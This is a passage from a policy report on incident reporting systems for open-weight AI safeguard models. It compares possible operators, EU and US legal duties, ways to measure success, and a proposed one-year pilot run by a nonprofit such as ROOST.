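| Design choice | Options | Suggestion for safeguard models |
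|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Deployers, moderators and researchers report to one independent body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights; methods of defeating a filter go to a security centre |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
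| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: the operator knows who reported and the developer need not |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and publication |

The other choices depend largely on the policy goal. People report their own mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but holding someone to account requires names, evidence and penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both goals, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

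In the United States, the FAA regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The American rail regulator copied this arrangement, again with NASA as the operator, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. An independent operator is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing its programme, and labour unions helped run some of its other reporting programmes. AI companies have almost no unions, and competition makes them wary of sharing information.

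Holding companies accountable also has benefits. Wei and Heim describe a study of American state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

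A voluntary system would not force a platform to act when it knows its filter is failing. A regulator should therefore have its own channel for reports of deaths and serious injuries, separate from the one moderators use to report what a filter misses.

### Five possible operators

| Operator | Independence | Access to deployers | Technical skill | Funding | Power to compel action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
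| Developer | Low | Only those who make contact | High for its own model | Its own budget, which it can cut | None over deployers |
| Hosting site | Moderate; developers supply its content | Can post notices where people download | High for files, lower for policies | Business income | Can restrict the files it hosts |
| Nonprofit such as ROOST | Moderate; some partners make models | Good among users of its tools | Good, with help from members | Grants and donations, which may end | None except publicity |
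| Security coordination centre | High | Good with software companies, poor with forums | High for attacks, lower for moderation | Largely public money | Can publish if a company does not respond |
| Public regulator | High from companies, lower from politicians | Can demand information | Often has to hire it | Public budget | Orders, inspections and fines |

A developer should accept reports even if other organizations do too, because it can rerun and correct its own model fastest. But it sees only complaints about its own products and cannot compare them with complaints about others. Many complaints would also never reach the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For a safeguard model, the platform takes the place of the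 shop, so whoever runs the reporting system needs good contacts with platforms.

Sites that host open models know more than developers about where those models go. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, suggest that these sites regularly publish reports on how widely people adopt the hosted models. Reports based on download counts would measure adoption only roughly, and counting downloads is much easier than judging whether a model misapplied a forum's policy. A site that investigated failures would also have to criticise the companies whose models attract its visitors.

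ROOST has an advantage over all the other candidates because, in addition to its model community, it publishes two moderation tools. They are Coop, a free program for reviewing content, and Osprey, a rules engine that Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use. ROOST could add a "the filter should have caught this" button to Coop, so that moderators could create draft reports in software they already have open.

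ROOST calls itself independent and is a public charity, but its partners include OpenAI, Google, Roblox and Hugging Face. If it ran the reporting system, it would have to publish failures in its partners' models. It could limit this conflict of interest by adopting three rules before the first report arrives. It would publish every confirmed failure on a fixed schedule, let developers correct factual errors but not delay publication, and take no more than a fifth of the project's budget from any one developer.

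Only a regulator can force a company to act. The Council of the EU (2026) set out new powers for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, demand explanations and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. Even these powers work poorly for downloaded models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legal definition of a recall, which includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Model A's developer cannot disable a copy on the forum's computer, so an authority would have to find the deployers and issue a separate order to each.

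Regulators can also have a reason not to ask for reports. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid collecting evidence of failures that would reflect badly on its own work.

A nonprofit should probably receive the reports, sort them and look for patterns, while developers correct their models and hosting sites display the warnings. The nonprofit would send CERT/CC any reported methods of defeating a filter. ROOST is the most plausible candidate today because it already works with both deployers and developers.

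Reporters should not have to understand this division of labour. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of accidents as different as chemical spills and train crashes and sends each to the right agency. Cybersecurity reporting in the US is more complicated, because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. A nonprofit could give reporters one place to send reports and pass them on in a common format such as FLARE-AI's.

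### The case for adverse event reporting

An adverse event is a harmful or unwanted outcome that follows the use of a product. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should collect reports of such events for AI, because nobody can predict every risk before release and companies hold most of the evidence about what happens later. They add that politicians without that evidence argue from ideology, and that agencies are short of money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic.

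Reporting helps with each of these problems. An agency does not need to list the possible harms in advance, because reports can describe harms that nobody expected. Each report is triggered by a real event, so a company has less freedom to choose what it discloses than it would in a general statement about its risks. Receiving reports also costs an agency less than inspecting every company.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend initially requiring developers to report only a short list of severe events, while users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. The agency would widen the list as it learned. Drug law also developed in stages. After an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress did not require them to report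 adverse reactions until 1962.

A report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote at the request of California's governor also favours mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. This support is not independent, because Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho all worked on the report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting.

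The proposed duty falls on developers because they understand their models best. This makes sense for a company that hosts its own chatbot and keeps the logs. Model A's developer understands the model but never sees it in use, so it would have few failures to report beyond those that deployers had already reported to it. For open-weight models, it would be more useful to require large platforms to report severe failures and developers to respond to those reports. Small forums should stay exempt, because they might choose to run no filter if using one came with a legal duty to report.

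The California report also proposes excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. This would be a mistake for safeguard models. Model A could pass a thorough English test, earning its developer the exemption, and still miss a third of Portuguese messages about self-harm.

### Cost, liability and reports that nobody acts on

A national reporting system can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA would need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be far greater because such incidents are so costly. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, argues that a system can start small, grow in stages and use partnerships instead of a new agency.

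That reply is reasonable for safeguard models, where a nonprofit could begin with two staff. But it does not show that reporting is the best use of the money, and Wei and Heim say they did not compare full costs and benefits. Scheduled tests are the cheap alternative, so reports are worth paying for only if they reveal failures that the tests miss.

Liability is a harder problem, because a company's lawyers may advise it not to report a failure, or even not to record it. Wei and Heim describe firms that keep fewer records when they expect a lawsuit. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

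Governments can grant reporters legal protection. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and found that the aviation system shields reporters from both civil liability and FAA penalties. CERT/CC offers no liability protection, and the AI Incident Database has no formal protection. A nonprofit such as ROOST could not promise immunity, but it could delete a reporter's name once the follow-up was complete and keep only the technical facts, so that a court could not order it to hand over the name.

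Any legal protection should cover the report but still allow claims over the failure it describes. An injured teenager's family could still sue a negligent platform using its logs, but could not use its report to ROOST as an admission.

The third objection is that reports pile up and nobody acts on them. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of about 950 medical devices with AI functions approved between 2010 and 2023, supports this objection. It concluded that the US Food and Drug Administration's existing system for adverse event reports was insufficient for assessing whether these devices were safe and effective. This is worrying because the agency has legal powers, trained staff and decades of practice. It also weakens Gailmard and colleagues' recommendation to send reports about AI in medical devices through the agency's existing channels.

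The California report accepts part of the objection. It says that reporting works when agencies have the staff to read reports and can use existing powers to act on them, and it warns that even mandatory systems can have low compliance. Gailmard and colleagues give the more encouraging example of a pilot that began in 2022, in which CISA warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The warnings led to fixes for more than three million vulnerabilities. CISA could contact the owners directly, but the operator of a reporting system for open-weight models would first have to find out who runs them.

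### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main European or American AI laws requires anyone to report an ordinary miss by a small, free safeguard model. The table shows how five sets of duties apply to the hypothetical Model A, its developer and the Portuguese-language forum.

| Law | What triggers a report | Is Model A covered? | Is its developer covered? | Is the forum covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
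| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Not as a forum filter | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | No, far too small | Only for any very large model it also makes | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Probably not, if released outside any business | Unclear if the release is part of its business | No, but a seller of moderation software may be |
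| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident | No | Only for any frontier model it also makes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | No | Only if it is a large frontier developer | No |

#### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's notice on its draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025). A provider can be anyone who develops a system and releases it under their own name, even for free. A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law.

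This duty does not apply to Model A. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exams and policing, but not ordinary content moderation. The invented miss also caused no known injury, so it would not be a serious incident even if Model A were high-risk.

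The Act's definition of "safety component" could bring a few safeguard models back within its scope. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which seems to describe a self-harm filter well. But such a component makes a system high-risk only if it is part of a product that is covered by EU product law and needs an outside safety assessment. A filter in a talking toy might qualify. The toy's maker would then have to report serious incidents, but the developer of the free model would not.

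Even that maker has time to prepare, because a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most other pending parts of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. But Article 73 appears to have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

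The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms. The office will receive reports of serious incidents from the providers it supervises, but only for high-risk systems, so it would still receive none about a social network's ordinary filter.

The Act comes closest to making a developer pass on known failures when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. The developer must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly stated that nobody may use the system that way. Many developers will presumably add that statement.

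#### The largest general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty under Article 55. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* confirms that the guidance on Article 73 does not cover them. The Commission published a reporting form for these developers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows Commitment 9 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. Signatories promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

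The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. A standard estimate is that training uses six calculations for each parameter and each token, or piece of text. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's Shieldstral, would reach the limit only after

10^25 / (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 tokens.

That is about 560 trillion tokens, far more text than developers normally use for a model of this size.

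The AI Office could still learn of a safeguard failure indirectly. If a chatbot built on one of the largest models gave advice that led to a death, and a safeguard model had approved the reply, the developer of the chatbot's underlying model would have to report the death. A good report would mention the safeguard model, but that model's developer might never hear about the failure.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

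The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that companies supply in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

The missed Portuguese message would not count, since nobody attacked anything. The string of symbols that spammers use to defeat Model A could count as exploiting a vulnerability if a company sells moderation software that contains the model. Free software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, but it is unclear how this applies to a company that gives away a model and sells related services. It is also unclear whether a weakness in trained parameters is a software vulnerability.

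From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever maintains that component, even if the component is free. These reports could be useful to Model A's developer, but they would cover only security problems and come only from deployers that sell a product.

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that causes injury. The public can also report these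 incidents. A harmful message that a safety model misses on a forum would not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. OpenAI is large enough to fall under both state laws, but neither requires it to report a wrong verdict by gpt-oss-safeguard.

There is a good argument for exempting small models. Tse and colleagues want governance to concentrate on the most capable open-weight models so that it does not burden everyone else, and a charity that was legally required to file reports might stop publishing its filter. But the exemption means that nearly all information about ordinary misses will have to come from voluntary reports.

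### Measuring whether the system works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it rises with publicity and when models are worse. Five other measures better reflect the purpose of a reporting system. The targets are suggestions for the first year.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first found through reports | Confirmed weaknesses that a report revealed before any test, audit or research paper did, as a share of all confirmed weaknesses | At least 20% |
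| Time to a warning | Median time from the first report of a confirmed weakness to a public warning | 14 days or less |
| Signals confirmed | Signals that a test with new messages confirms, as a share of those investigated | 20–80% |
| Deployers reached | Deployers that take a precaution within 30 days or explain why they need none, as a share of participants running the affected version | At least 70% |
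| Reporters answered | Reporters who learn the result within 30 days, as a share of all reporters | At least 90% |

Each weakness should count once, however many messages illustrate it. The time to a warning has to include weaknesses without a warning yet, counted as the longest waits. Otherwise, a system with two quick warnings and ten forgotten weaknesses would look excellent.

The target share of confirmed signals has an upper limit because a very high share would suggest that staff investigate only the obvious cases, while a very low one would mean they spend most of their time on coincidences. The figure for deployers reached covers only participating deployers, since nobody has a list of the others.

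### A one-year pilot

A nonprofit, preferably ROOST, could test the system for a year with three open-weight safeguard models and 30 deployers. At least half of the deployers should work mainly in languages other than English, and ten should be volunteer-run. If each deployer sent one report a month, the pilot would receive 360 reports, or about seven a week.

Running the reporting system for a year would require a full-time coordinator and a half-time engineer. A rough budget is $225,000 for staff and $75,000 for translation and for paying small deployers to audit messages their filters passed. The developers would agree in advance to rerun reported failures and accept the publication schedule. Before the year began, the coordinator would test the reporting form with a few volunteer moderators and settle on a short list of content types.

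A separate team would test the three models every month without seeing the reports. Both groups would date their findings to show which found each weakness first. Five of the deployers would audit random samples of messages the models had passed, which would also provide the first measured under-reporting rate for safeguard models.

The results would be imprecise. If the year produced 40 confirmed weaknesses and reports were the first to reveal ten of them, the share would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. That is precise enough to decide whether to continue, but not to compare operators.

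The nonprofit should end the pilot after 12 months if fewer than three confirmed weaknesses were first revealed through reports. This rule is unlikely to end a good pilot or continue a poor one by chance. If there are 40 weaknesses in the year, a system that meets the 20% target would find eight on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, it would have only about a 1% chance of finding fewer than three. A system that finds one a year on average would have about an 8% chance of finding three or more, which would allow the pilot to continue.

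If a private message leaks during the pilot, the nonprofit should stop accepting reports until it has fixed the cause. If fewer than half of the reporters have had an answer after six months, it should stop inviting new reports until staff have cleared the backlog. The nonprofit should publish all five measures at the end, even if the pilot fails, and offer any remaining money to the team running the scheduled tests.
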